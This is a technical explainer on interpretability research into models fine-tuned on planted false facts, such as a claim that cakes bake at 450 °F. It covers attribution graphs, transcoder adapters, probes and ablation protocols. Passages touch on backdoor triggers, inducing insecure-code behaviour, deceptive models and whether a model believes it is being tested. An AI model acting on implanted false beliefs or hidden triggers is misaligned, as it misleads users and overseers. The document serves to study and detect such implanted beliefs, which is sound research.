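A truth probe or a falsity score can suggest that the SDF model represents 450 °F as correct, but neither shows how the model gets from the word "cake" to that number, or whether it uses the same stored claim to work out how quickly a bakery's ovens wear out. To study this, a researcher can build an attribution graph, a diagram of the features active on one prompt and how strongly each affected the others.

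### Building an attribution graph

It is hard to trace effects from one SAE feature to another because the MLP layers' nonlinear functions come between them. A transcoder avoids this problem. It is a sparse network like an SAE, but it learns to predict an MLP layer's output from its input, so its features can replace the layer. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used a cross-layer version, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. They trained these transcoders for a small 18-layer model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model in which Wang, Griffin and colleagues implanted the cake claim.

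The method has five steps:

1. Replace the MLP layers with transcoder features. The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, and the resulting "replacement model" predicted the same next token as the real one on 50% of test prompts. (The test used only prompts that the real model got right with less than 80% confidence.)
2. For the prompt under study, add error nodes containing whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce. Freeze the attention patterns, which set how much each position reads from earlier ones, at their values in the real model, and do the same for the rescaling steps. The output now matches the real model's exactly.
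3. Calculate the direct effect of each active feature on every later one.
4. Prune the graph. The default settings remove about nine in ten nodes and reduce the share of the behaviour explained by about 20%.
5. Group features with similar roles, label the groups, and change them in the real model to see whether the predicted effects occur.

The third step is simple because freezing leaves only one nonlinear operation, the threshold that a feature's input must exceed for the feature to be active. The effect of feature s on a later feature t is

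A(s→t) = a_s × w(s→t)

where a_s is the activation of s, and w(s→t) adds up the direct paths between the two features, including those through attention heads. The effects on a feature add up to its input. Suppose a feature that promotes "450" receives 2.0 × 0.3 = 0.6 from "cake", 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6 from "oven temperature" and 0.1 from error nodes. Its input is 1.3, and the two labelled features account for 92% of it.

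For the cake claim, tracing back from logit(450) − logit(350) makes more sense than tracing back from logit(450) alone. In their study of arithmetic, Ameisen and colleagues found features that promote numbers with a particular ending. A feature for numbers ending in "50" would raise both logits and have little effect on the choice between them.

The 18-layer model's graph for "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" had two main paths. One ran from "plays" and "sport" to features that promote sports in general, and the other ran from Jordan's name to features about basketball. Suppressing the features at the start of either path strongly affected the answer but affected the other path much less, so the two worked in parallel. A graph for the cake question might look similar, with one path promoting oven temperatures in general and another promoting 450.

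In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) report that their graphs for Haiku gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the examples they present are successes. Their transcoder had 30 million features and an average reconstruction error of 21.7%.

Freezing attention also limits the graph, which shows what information moved between positions but not why the model attended to it. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku when the Second World War ended and offered three dates. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature for text following "(b)", but it didn't show how the model had chosen 1945. Two-option questions about cake temperatures could have the same problem, so a prompt that stops just before the temperature is better. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues,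 2025) describes a way to add explanations of attention patterns to the graphs.

### Transcoders that predate the fact

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a library that builds attribution graphs for popular open-weight models. The library, *circuit-tracer*, needs transcoders that someone has already trained, and for an SDF model the available ones will usually come from the original model. If T is such a transcoder, its error on the fine-tuned model is

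MLP_ft(x) − T(x) = [MLP_pre(x) − T(x)] + [MLP_ft(x) − MLP_pre(x)]

The first bracket is the ordinary reconstruction error. The second is the change that the MLP layer learned in fine-tuning, which may include the implanted fact. In the worked example, the error nodes' contribution might rise from 0.1 to 1.9, which is 61% of the feature's input. Error nodes have no inputs of their own in the graph, so the trace would stop where the new fact enters the computation.

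A researcher who has both sets of weights can calculate the second bracket exactly and give it a separate node. This would show how much the learned change contributes at each layer and token, though not what it consists of. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, break it down further by training a transcoder on the change alone, so that

MLP_pre(x) + T(x) ≈ MLP_ft(x)

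One study compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version fine-tuned on a larger model's reasoning transcripts, using 8,192 features in each of 28 layers. An important baseline was a hybrid model with the original MLP weights and all other weights from the fine-tuned model. The table shows how often each model's top prediction differed from the reasoning model's.

| Model | Different top prediction |
|---|---|
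| Original | 39.2% |
| Hybrid | 28.5% |
| Hybrid with the sparsest adapter (0.1 active features per layer and token) | 13.6% |
| Hybrid with the densest adapter (10 active features) | 9.2% |
| Hybrid with its MLP layers retrained to imitate the reasoning model | 8.5% |

Ordinary transcoders typically need 20 to 200 active features, so the change was much easier to describe than the whole computation. The adapters also recovered 50–90% of the reasoning model's accuracy gains on most benchmarks.

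Hu and colleagues then built a graph for the word "Wait", which the reasoning model often wrote after reaching an answer. The main contributors were features that promote hesitation words, which received input from features active on the formatting markers around the user's message. The researchers found no meaningful contribution from the proposed answer and no features for checking it, so "Wait" didn't seem to depend on the model detecting a mistake.

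The test of this circuit used all 5,623 features of these two types, 2.4% of the total. Removing them reduced the frequency of "wait" from 5.5 to 0.5 per 1,000 tokens. Adding them to the hybrid model raised the frequency from almost zero to 8.2, but adding either type alone raised it to no more than 1.5. Changing 50,000 random features had a smaller effect.

The same method should be useful for an SDF model, although Hu and colleagues tested only this one pair of models. Their adapters don't explain changes to attention or embeddings, and the grafting experiments found learned facts partly in late attention output matrices, so it makes sense to try the hybrid baseline first. If an SDF model with its original MLP weights still prefers 450 °F, an MLP adapter can't explain the preference. Most of the adapter's features may also have little to do with the temperature. In the reasoning model,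 only 8.6% of the sampled features related directly to reasoning, while 37% responded to technical content and about 48% looked like ordinary language features.

### Whether the model answers at all

Before a model gives a fact about someone, it may first have to recognise the name. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for features that track this in Gemma 2 models. They asked about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. For each SAE feature, they calculated

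separation = share of known entities that activate it − share of unknown entities that activate it

They measured activations at the last token of the name and chose the feature with the highest minimum score across the four entity types. Reversing the subtraction gave a feature for unknown entities. The best features were in the middle layers.

They then steered the chat version of Gemma 2 2B on 100 questions about unknown entities. Strengthening the unknown-entity feature made the model refuse almost every question, and strengthening the known-entity feature made refusals slightly less common. When they changed the weights so that no component could write in the unknown-entity direction, refusals fell sharply. They used random features as controls, but the steering was strong, with a steering vector about twice as long as the residual stream vector. The effects were smaller in Gemma 2 9B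 and Llama 3.1 8B.

The unknown-entity feature also reduced attention to the name by heads in later layers, including heads that normally extract facts about the entity. This could stop a model from using the information from subject enrichment even when that information is present.

Lindsey and colleagues found a related circuit in Haiku. Features for "can't answer" are active by default when a user asks a question, and features for known entities suppress them. When the researchers activated the known-entity features on a question about Michael Batkin, an unknown name, Haiku named an apparently random sport. The circuit can also fail without intervention. Haiku recognised the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and credited him with a well-known paper that he didn't write.

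These findings suggest what SDF should do to an invented baking expert who appears throughout the documents:

- At the end of the expert's name, the unknown-entity feature should weaken and the known-entity feature should strengthen.
- Heads that extract facts should read more from the name.
- The "can't answer" features should weaken, making the model more willing to answer.
- The model may invent details that the documents never gave, such as the expert's birthplace.

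Neither study tested an entity that a model had learned about in fine-tuning, although Ferrando and colleagues found that song titles released after the models' cutoff activated the unknown-entity features more often. A useful control would be a model fine-tuned on documents that repeat the expert's name but say almost nothing about them. If the features changed as much in that model, they would be tracking familiarity with the name. A second control would be to test made-up names that aren't in the documents, because reality drift might affect the same features.

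Recognition probably matters much less for the temperature. The original model already has information about cakes and readily answers the question, so the implanted claim has to outweigh another answer rather than a refusal.

### Conclusions that the documents never state

Feng and colleagues proposed in December 2024 that the components that store a fine-tuned fact work together with others formed in pretraining. When a model fine-tuned on the fact that John Doe's city is Tokyo is asked what language people speak in his city, "upstream" components query the stored fact, "informative" components supply "Tokyo", and "downstream" components process it to reach "Japanese".

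Lindsey and colleagues traced a similar chain for facts Haiku had already learned. To complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model activated features for Texas and then features that promote "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". A more direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin" operated alongside the two-step route.

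In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) found a simpler mechanism in Gemma 3 12B. In one task, they trained the model to choose the safe option in many situations without labelling it as safe, and the model then described itself as cautious. They compared the vectors that a single-layer LoRA adapter added at 20 tokens of a training example and 20 tokens of an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Nearly all of these vectors lay along the same line.

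The adapter was therefore roughly adding one fixed steering vector to everything the model read. When the researchers converted the vector for safe behaviour into words, the top results included "lowering" and "cautious". They also trained steering vectors from scratch, without an adapter, and these generalised at least as well as the adapters on every task except the backdoors, where neither method generalised. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) extends the analysis to models trained to write insecure code and to play a word game called Make Me Say.

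Two of Wang and colleagues' tasks come closer to implanting a fact. In one, the model had to infer from distances and directions that "City 12345" was a real city such as Tokyo. In the other, it had to identify a mathematical function from its inputs and outputs. For these tasks, the researchers added the trained steering vector only at the codename. They suggest that the vector moves the codename towards a concept the model already has, which existing circuits can then use. However, the learned vectors were not very similar to the obvious candidate, the activation for the real concept minus that for the codename, and different random seeds gave quite different vectors.

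In both accounts, fine-tuning uses machinery from pretraining, but the accounts suit different cases. A constant vector can explain a general disposition, such as caution or a pull towards baking. A vector added only at a name can explain how that name comes to stand for a familiar concept. Extractive structures better explain cases where the model has to look up a specific fact and combine it with others.

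The cake temperature seems to belong with the specific facts, because a fixed vector that made 450 more likely at the last token would normally do so for roast chicken and meringues too. In Wang and colleagues' backdoor experiment, however, the same vector was always added to the last token, yet the model made risky choices only when a trigger was present. Preliminary evidence suggests that the vector changed what the last token attended to. A fixed vector could, in principle, make the last token attend to "cake" in the same way.

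To test this in an SDF model, a researcher could replace the adapter's output with a constant vector, its average over unrelated text. If the model then recommended 450 °F only for cakes, that vector would be enough to explain the direct answer. If the model recommended 450 °F for everything, or only talked more about baking, the vector would not explain the cake fact.

How far the claim spreads may also depend on what the model represented before SDF. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* reports a correlation of 0.87–0.92, depending on the model, between linear readability and generalisation. The correlation was still 0.70–0.82 after controlling for recall, the amount of data and how common the subjects were. The fine-tuned models' wrong answers also often matched categories that the linear classifier had ranked highly. By analogy, a model trained on sponges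 and layer cakes might extend 450 °F to cupcakes if its original activations clearly grouped all three together.

### A possible circuit for the cake claim

What follows is a hypothesis, not something researchers have found in a model. For the direct prompt "The right oven temperature for baking a cake is", the circuit might have three paths:

- "oven temperature" → features that promote temperatures in general
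- "cake" → features for the implanted temperature → "450"
- "cake" → features for the original temperature → "350"

A two-step prompt could be "Compared with an oven kept at 400 °F, one kept at the right temperature for cakes wears out". A model using the implanted claim should continue with "faster", and one using the original fact should continue with "slower". The number 400 is useful here because it lies between the two temperatures, and the prompt contains neither of them. The proposed path is

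"cake" → implanted temperature → hotter than 400 °F → more wear → "faster"

If this hypothesis is right, inhibiting the features for the implanted temperature should weaken both "450" and "faster". A stronger test, modeled on the Texas experiment, would replace those features with the corresponding features from a prompt about meringues, which dry in a cool oven. The model should then switch from "faster" to "slower", while its general knowledge that heat wears out ovens should stay the same.

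The answer could also come from a shortcut. SDF documents describe a claim's consequences, so some may include the statement that cake ovens wear out quickly. If the model still answers "faster" after the temperature features are removed, it may have memorised that consequence separately. Searching the documents for statements about oven wear before choosing the question would help avoid this.

### Erased, suppressed or outvoted

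After fine-tuning, the old answer of 350 °F could be erased, suppressed or outvoted. It is erased if the model no longer retrieves it. It is suppressed if the model could still retrieve it but something learned in fine-tuning inhibits the features involved. It is outvoted if those features remain active but the support for 450 is stronger. Lindsey and colleagues use the last term for the Batkin question, where features promoting a sport were active but the path leading to an apology was stronger.

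The output alone can't distinguish these cases. In the invented example below, logit(450) − logit(350) is 2 in all three.

| Fate of the old fact | Support for 450 | Support for 350 | Difference after removing support for 450 | Difference after removing any inhibition of 350 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erased | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Suppressed | 2 | 0, but 4 without inhibition | 0 | −2 |
| Outvoted | 6 | 4 | −4 | 2 |

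If the model still supports the old answer, 350, but supports 450 more strongly, removing the support for 450 brings 350 back immediately. It is harder to tell whether 350 was suppressed or erased, because the researcher has to find the inhibition first and an attribution graph normally shows only active features. One solution is to run both models on the same prompt, list the features for 350 that are active only in the original, and trace what lowers their input in the SDF model. Lindsey and colleagues similarly compared known and unknown names to study the "can't answer" features.

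Some obvious tests give misleading results. Removing the whole LoRA adapter brings back 350 °F in every case, because the original weights never changed. Copying the features for 350 from the original model into the SDF model may also bring it back in every case, but this shows only that later layers can still turn those features into an answer.

Strong inhibition can also mislead. Ameisen and colleagues often reverse a feature's activation instead of setting it to zero. In the erased case, reversing the support for 450 would change it from 2 to −2, so the model would favour 350 over 450 even though it no longer retrieved 350. Checking whether the model also favours 350 over other plausible temperatures, such as 375, would reveal this.

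The original weights may still produce the old answer even when it seems to have been erased. An adapted matrix outputs Wx + BAx, and the original term, Wx, might still promote 350 while the adapter term, BAx, cancels it and promotes 450. Later layers would then receive no trace of 350. Calculating the two terms separately would reveal the cancellation.

Some evidence suggests that the old fact survives fine-tuning. In its reasoning transcript, the cake version of Qwen3-32B mentioned both temperatures, which counts against complete erasure in that model. In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2024) investigated whether fine-tuning creates new capabilities or only modifies old ones. Hu and colleagues cite this work as evidence that fine-tuning can produce simple wrappers around existing capabilities. However, facts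 may behave differently from the procedures in that study, and whether the old fact survives could vary from one implanted claim to another.

### Checking the circuit

A convincing graph can still be wrong about the real model, because a transcoder may reproduce an MLP layer's output by a different mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.72 between the influence of features on one another in their graphs and the effects of ablating those features in the real model. When they made the same changes in the real model and in the version with error nodes, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8). The differences grew considerably over further layers, so a direct link between neighbouring layers is more trustworthy than a long chain of links.

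**Sufficiency.** Adding the circuit's features to the original model, or to a hybrid with the original MLP weights, should make it favour 450 °F without a hint in the prompt. Any claim to have found the whole circuit has to pass this test, but the simplified diagrams in *Circuit Tracing* don't have to, since they omit necessary but uninteresting parts on purpose.

**Necessity.** Removing the circuit from the SDF model should weaken the preference for 450 °F. This test needs the same controls as ablating a single feature. If the preference doesn't weaken, the circuit could still matter, because another path may lead to the same answer.

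An attribution graph covers only one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completed with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. The features that promote "450" may also vary from prompt to prompt, so the circuit needs testing on differently phrased prompts that weren't used to choose its features.

Ameisen and colleagues keep attention patterns fixed when they intervene, and block indirect effects within the layers they change. This isolates the direct effect but can hide compensation by other components. A researcher should therefore repeat each intervention with the rest of the model free to respond. If removing a feature group lowers the logit difference by 3 with everything else fixed but by only 1 when the model can respond, other components have made up the remaining 2. These components are likely to be on the two retrieval routes found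 with *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, so it is worth removing the features at "cake" and at the last token both separately and together.

The researcher should also choose the feature labels, layers and intervention strengths before seeing the results. Ameisen and colleagues usually tried a range of layers and reported the one with the largest effect, which is reasonable for exploring a circuit but can make the evidence for it look stronger than it is.

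## Telling a stored belief from mere recall

A circuit can pass the tests of sufficiency and necessity and still store something other than a belief. If the model had only learned a phrase about cakes and 450 °F, removing the circuit would weaken the answer just as much. To interpret the result, a researcher has to decide beforehand what a belief would look like inside the model and how it would differ from other causes of the same answer.

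### Four criteria for a belief

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four criteria for treating an internal representation as a belief. A representation can meet each one to a greater or lesser degree. The last column of the table below restates the criteria as tests of the cake claim.

| Criterion | Requirement | Test on an SDF model |
|---|---|---|
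| Accuracy | Readings are mostly right on subjects where the model should know the truth | Check the truth probe on settled facts, before and after SDF |
| Coherence | Readings are logically consistent and survive rewording | Compare "Cakes bake at 450 °F" with its negation, with "about 230 °C" and with the claim joined to a known truth |
| Uniformity | The same way of reading the representation works across subjects | Train the probe on cities and numbers, then apply it unchanged to cakes |
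| Use | The model relies on the representation when it produces text | Shift the claim's activation towards "false" and see whether recipes and maintenance budgets both change |

Accuracy is a test of the method, which researchers have to show works on true beliefs before they use it to find false ones, so requiring accuracy does not rule out implanted falsehoods. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring *reasonable* beliefs instead, which are beliefs that the training evidence supports. They decided against it because it is hard to say what a model should conclude from training on most of the internet, though they allow that the criterion might suit models trained on synthetic data. SDF is such a case, since the researcher wrote the evidence. A reasonable model would move towards 450 °F for cakes as it trained on more of the documents, but it would have no reason to change its belief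 about meringues.

None of the criteria is enough alone. A probe could do well on both accuracy and coherence by tracking what people commonly believe, a confound that Marks and Tegmark acknowledged. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein took probes that were over 80% accurate on common facts and added negated statements to the test. Accuracy fell to 40–60%, even when the probes had some training on other negations.

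Use is the hardest criterion to test. Herrmann and Levinstein give the example of a model that represents "umbrellas help keep people dry" as true. If a researcher pushes the activation for that sentence towards "false" and the model then recommends taking a newspaper out in the rain, the model was using the representation. They expect answers to get worse when a true belief becomes false. The cake claim is already false, so pushing it towards "false" should improve the model's recipes. But what a model writes also depends on its aims. A deceptive model would also use its beliefs, but its answers would be very different.

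### If behaviour is all that counts

Many accounts of belief don't require any particular internal representation. In decision theory, Frank Ramsey, Leonard Savage and others showed how to reconstruct an agent's beliefs from its preferences. For example, if someone would rather win a dollar if it rains than if it snows, they think rain is more likely. The philosopher Donald Davidson held that an interpreter can work out what a speaker believes from what the speaker says and does, by assuming that the speaker is right about most things.

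Herrmann and Levinstein accept that internal representations aren't necessary for belief in general, but they argue for looking inside language models because other evidence is limited. It is unclear whether a model has preferences, nobody can pay it for an honest forecast, and its only behaviour is text, whereas researchers can inspect and change every activation. The point about behaviour has weakened somewhat since 2024, because Slocum and colleagues gave their models tools and had them write code for a smart oven, which is closer to acting on a belief than answering a question.

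If the behavioural view is right, internal evidence can never overrule behaviour. Suppose a probe classifies the 450 °F claim as false in a model that uses 450 °F in every recipe, estimate and argument anyone can devise. On the behavioural view, the model believes the claim and the probe is measuring something else. On Herrmann and Levinstein's view, the researcher should look for another representation that guides the answers. If there were none, the researcher would have less reason to say that the model believes the claim.

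The views differ less in practice, where behavioural evidence is always incomplete. Sutradhar and Roger use the behavioural definition, but they don't claim that a model believes facts about its own situation, such as whether someone is testing it. A model might act on such a fact because it believes the fact or because it is going along with the prompt. A behaviourist would see no difference between these explanations if they predicted the same behaviour in every situation, but if their predictions differ in some situations, internal evidence can help identify which ones.

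A researcher could test whether the probe helps by measuring belief in half of a set of contexts, using those measurements to predict the results in the other half, and checking whether adding the probe's readings improves the prediction. If it doesn't, someone who defines belief by behaviour has no reason to use the probe.

### Four explanations for the same answer

A model that answers "450 °F" may believe it, only recall it, be repeating a source's claim, or be generally biased towards the subject and wording of the documents. The table gives the internal results to expect in each case. "Claim features" are those a researcher has found by searching for features that promote 450 over 350 on direct questions. "Source features" are active when a model answers on someone else's authority.

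| Explanation | Truth features | Source features | Direct questions after ablating the claim features | Indirect inferences after the same ablation | Old fact (350 °F) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | 450 registers as true and 350 as false, however worded | Inactive | 450 weakens in every wording | Estimates also move back towards 350 | Outvoted, suppressed or erased |
| Mere recall | No stable reading for 450 | Inactive | 450 weakens, mostly in wordings like the documents' | No change, because they never used 450 | Still registers as true and supplies the indirect answers |
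| Following a source | 450 registers as true only after words like "the documents say" | Active | 450 weakens, as it does after ablating the source features | Estimates move back after either ablation | Still registers as true, and returns if the source is discredited |
| Topic bias | Many claims in the documents' style register as truer, including 500 °F | Inactive | 450 weakens along with other words from the documents | Baking comes up less often, but estimates hardly move | Intact |

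These are predictions, and a real model may well show a mixture of belief and recall. For example, it could believe that cakes need a hot oven but merely recall the specific temperature.

### Detecting that a model is following a source

The simplest way to detect source-following is to check whether the answer cites the source, as a judge model did in Sutradhar and Roger's experiments. In one comparison, the original Qwen3-8B acted on the fact in 30% of responses, but only 8% of responses did so without citing the prompt. After training on 40 other facts, with 500 documents for each, these figures rose to 57% and 32%, so nearly half of the responses that acted on the fact still cited the prompt.

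A response's text can also fail to show that the model is relying on a source. In one of the paper's example transcripts, about the false fact that Mark Zuckerberg invented Python in 2015, the judge classed the response as believing the fact without citing the prompt. But the model's reasoning includes the phrase "as per the given account". The judge's decision is defensible because the question used similar words, but the model may still have been reporting a story. A feature that tracks answering from a source might have shown this.

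In *Sparse Latents Steer Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Xin, Zhou and colleagues (2025) report features of roughly this kind. They studied systems that fetch a document and add it to the prompt before the model answers. If the document conflicts with what the model learned in training, the model has to rely on one or the other. Using existing SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, they compared 500 examples of document-based answers with 500 of memory-based ones. They looked for features that distinguished the two at the last token of the prompt, using the separation score that Ferrando and colleagues had applied to known and unknown entities.

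They then strengthened one high-scoring feature at a time on 300 new questions. Many of these features switched the model from memory to the document almost every time. Switching it from the document to memory worked less often. Random features from the same layers did much worse in both directions. Strengthening a successful feature for document-based answers also made four attention heads that copy information from the prompt attend more to the document. Random features had no clear effect on these heads.

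In the same paper, Xin and colleagues found features that made the model refuse to answer, which it did by writing "Unknown", as the prompt instructed. When they changed the required word to "NULL", features up to about layer 19 generally kept more of their effect, while the success rate of later ones dropped to roughly zero. The later features had been promoting the word "unknown" rather than the decision to refuse. Similarly, a source feature found in a late layer could only be promoting the phrase "according to".

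For the cake claim, the original model with the claim in its prompt is a good positive control. The source features should be active there, and ablating them should bring back 350 °F. If they are inactive in the SDF model when the prompt contains no document, the model isn't processing 450 °F as if it came from a document in the prompt.

That still leaves another kind of source-following. The SDF model may have learned that *baking authorities recommend* 450 °F and retrieve this from its weights. Xin and colleagues' features distinguish answers drawn from the prompt from answers drawn from memory, so they would classify this one as memory. A researcher would need a second contrast, between claims the model stores as facts and claims it stores only as other people's views, such as what astrologers say about Leos. The existing results come from short answers by one 8-billion-parameter model,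 so it is unclear whether the features would work on a long maintenance estimate.

### Whether neighbouring propositions change too

If coherence holds, a belief should affect related beliefs. One researcher tested this informally on Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. Each model learned one of three false facts: the bad baking advice, a new dwarf planet discovered in 2024, or the claim that the results of mathematical expressions depend on one's location. For each fact, the researcher wrote 20 "downstream" propositions that it should make more likely, 20 negations of these, and 20 unrelated statements. A mass-mean truth probe on the middle layer gave each proposition a probability. The table shows the averages before and after SDF.

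| Fact and model | The fact itself | Downstream propositions | Their negations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baking, 3B | 0.27 → 0.80 | 0.48 → 0.75 | 0.40 → 0.34 |
| Baking, 8B | 0.09 → 0.47 | 0.47 → 0.45 | 0.40 → 0.35 |
| Dwarf planet, 3B | 0.94 → 0.99 | 0.82 → 0.87 | 0.38 → 0.38 |
| Dwarf planet, 8B | 0.85 → 0.94 | 0.68 → 0.62 | 0.29 → 0.26 |
| Mathematics, 3B | 0.68 → 0.89 | 0.64 → 0.74 | 0.59 → 0.37 |
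| Mathematics, 8B | 0.40 → 0.94 | 0.44 → 0.60 | 0.54 → 0.28 |

The mathematics results look most like belief. In both models, the fact and its consequences became more probable and the negations less so. The baking result for the 8B model looks more like mere recall, since the probe's reading for the advice rose sharply while the readings for its consequences did not change. Even the reading for the advice ended just below 0.5, so the probe did not clearly classify it as true or false, although the model was trained on 40,000 documents containing it.

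The 3B model seems to have integrated the baking advice better, but SDF also changed its readings for unrelated statements, while the 8B model's readings for those stayed fairly stable. Some of the 3B model's apparent reasoning from the new fact may therefore have been a general disturbance.

The probe was also somewhat incoherent from the start. The probabilities of a proposition and its negation should add up to 1, and so should the averages for the two sets. Before SDF, the sums ranged from 0.87 for baking in the 8B model to 1.23 for mathematics in the 3B model. Afterwards they ranged from 0.80 to 1.25. A shift of a few hundredths, such as the fall from 0.47 to 0.45, means little when the errors are that large.

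Another control used 40 plainly true or false statements. In the 8B model, the gap between the average readings for true and false statements fell from 0.88 to between 0.67 and 0.78 after training on the false facts. It hardly moved after training on two sets of ordinary conversations. The researcher concluded that false facts in particular narrow the gap, but training on mathematical reasoning also lowered it to 0.75. A change of subject or style could therefore explain the drop, and synthetic documents about true facts would have been a better comparison.

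Some of the propositions were only loosely connected to the facts. One was that schools had updated their science curricula in 2025, which a model could doubt while fully accepting the new dwarf planet. For the cake claim, it would be better to use consequences that follow almost directly, such as "A cake goes into a hotter oven than a casserole at 350 °F". The choice of question matters for Fermi estimates too. In one of Sutradhar and Roger's examples, the false fact was the discovery of a planet with oceans orbiting Proxima Centauri, and the model had to estimate how long a probe would take to reach it. It answered 21.25 years, which is the distance to the star divided by the probe's speed, so a model that had never accepted the discovery could have given the same answer.

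### Training text that denies the claim

A model that treated its training documents as sources should respond differently to documents that endorse a claim and documents that reject it. The evidence so far suggests that the difference has surprisingly little effect. Slocum and colleagues found that labelling the documents as false lowered belief only for egregious facts. In informal fine-tuning experiments inspired by recent work on "negation neglect", LessWrong user gabeorosan similarly found that a plain statement such as "The document below is false" had little effect on how much the model came to believe the content.

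Two other kinds of denial worked much better in those experiments. Belief fell significantly when the text attributed the claim to a known fiction author or when a credible expert said it was false. The framings were about equally long, so length doesn't explain the difference. gabeorosan guesses that models respond to the kinds of denial that appeared in their pretraining data, where fiction has authors and experts correct mistakes, but a bare label in front of a document is unusual.

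That explanation is plausible, but it is untested and the post gives no figures. It is also slightly at odds with Slocum and colleagues' finding that the apparent credibility of the people and institutions in the documents made no clear difference. Perhaps a source matters when it changes whether the text counts as fact, and much less when it only changes how authoritative the text is.

For the cake claim, the researcher could attribute the same baking documents to a novelist. Like the model trained to pretend, this fiction framing could serve as a control for exposure without belief.

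### The protocol, worked through

Suppose a researcher has a candidate set of features for the cake claim and wants to know which row of the table applies. The procedure could be:

1. Implant the cake claim and a true fact in the same model, using the same recipe for both. The true fact should be new to the original model, such as a real event after its cutoff, or SDF will have little to add.
2. Find claim features for each fact using half of the direct questions, and keep the other half for testing.
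3. Collect 200 direct answers and 200 Fermi estimates for each fact, spread over many questions. Record the share that fits the implanted fact, and leave unclear answers in the total, because ablation may produce more of them.
4. Repeat this while ablating the cake features, then the true fact's features, then a random set of matched size and strength. Ablate them at every token, including the ones the model writes.
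5. Calculate how much of what SDF added has disappeared:

share lost = (S_implanted − S_ablated) / (S_implanted − S_original)

This is 1 minus the recovered share from the grafting tests, where S is the share of answers that fit the implanted fact. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Answers that fit the implanted fact | Original model | After SDF | Cake features ablated | True-fact features ablated | Random features ablated |
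|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cake, direct | 4% | 92% | 24% | 90% | 88% |
| Cake, Fermi estimates | 20% | 70% | 34% | 69% | 67% |
| True fact, direct | 10% | 90% | 87% | 26% | 86% |
| True fact, Fermi estimates | 15% | 75% | 72% | 33% | 72% |

For direct questions about cakes, the share lost is (92 − 24) / (92 − 4) = 0.77. For the estimates, it is (70 − 34) / (70 − 20) = 0.72. With the true fact's own features, the shares are 0.80 and 0.70, so the two facts behave alike. Random features remove at most 0.06 of any effect, and each fact's features barely affect the other fact.

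The loss on the estimates is evidence against mere recall. To test for topic bias, the researcher ablates the cake features and checks the model's other baking advice. The model still recommends frozen butter in 82% of answers, compared with 85% before, and mentions baking as often as it did. The features therefore represent something narrower than the subject of the documents.

The results so far fit both belief and source-following, so the researcher tests the source features. In the original model with the claim in its prompt, ablating them lowers the share of 450 °F answers from 80% to 25%, which shows that the intervention works. In the SDF model, it lowers the share only from 92% to 90%. A truth probe classifies 450 °F as true and 350 °F as false on 75% of questions, close to the 80% it reaches for the true fact and its false alternative. When the researcher ablates the cake features,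 70% of direct answers give 350 °F, so SDF hasn't erased the old fact. The results match the row for belief, though the model could have learned 450 °F as an authority's opinion, which these source features couldn't detect.

If the model had merely recalled the claim, SDF would hardly have changed its Fermi estimates. The share that fit the claim might have been 20% in the original model, 22% after SDF and 21% after ablation. The formula would give a loss of 0.5, but that would rest on a difference of two answers out of 200, so the informative result would be the small change after SDF.

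### A result that fits no row

Now suppose that everything is the same except that ablating the cake features lowers the Fermi estimates only from 70% to 65%. The share lost is 0.10, compared with 0.77 on direct questions. The model clearly uses the claim, or something like it, in its estimates, but the features behind the direct answer seem to contribute little. At least three explanations are possible:

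- The model uses a memorised shortcut, such as "cake ovens wear out quickly".
- It retrieves the temperature by another route while writing an estimate, so the feature set is incomplete.
- The features carry the number 450, while the estimates depend on a representation of a very hot oven.

If the first explanation is right, the model holds the claim only as a collection of sentences it recalls, whereas the other two explanations are compatible with belief. Sampling error adds to the uncertainty. With 200 answers in each condition, a 5-point fall has a standard error of nearly 5 points, so the true share lost could be anywhere from zero to about 0.3.

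The estimates for the true fact lost 0.70, so something differs between it and the cake claim. If they had also lost only 0.10, the result would reveal little about the cake claim, because a fact that the model had learned in the ordinary way would look the same. The researcher could then ask about consequences that appear nowhere in the documents, and search for features again using the estimates themselves. If ablating the new features also weakened the direct answer, the direct answer and the estimates would share a representation that the first search had missed. Until then, the researcher should treat the result as ambiguous.

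### Beliefs that hold in one setting only

The table also works only if a model treats a claim the same way in every task, which wasn't true of the gravity claim. Like Haiku, Slocum and colleagues' model used the false law of gravity to solve physics problems, but it called the law an error when they asked it to criticise a text. A researcher who tested only problem-solving would choose the table's first row, and one who tested only criticism might conclude that the model had never believed the claim.

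In another experiment, they also put the false claim in the system prompt of SDF models, expecting the two methods to reinforce each other. Belief rose marginally for subtle and before-cutoff facts but fell significantly for egregious ones. This result is harder to explain. A prompt asserting an implausible claim may make the model more likely to compare it with what it learned in pretraining. If so, repeating the claim would work a little like asking the model to criticize it.

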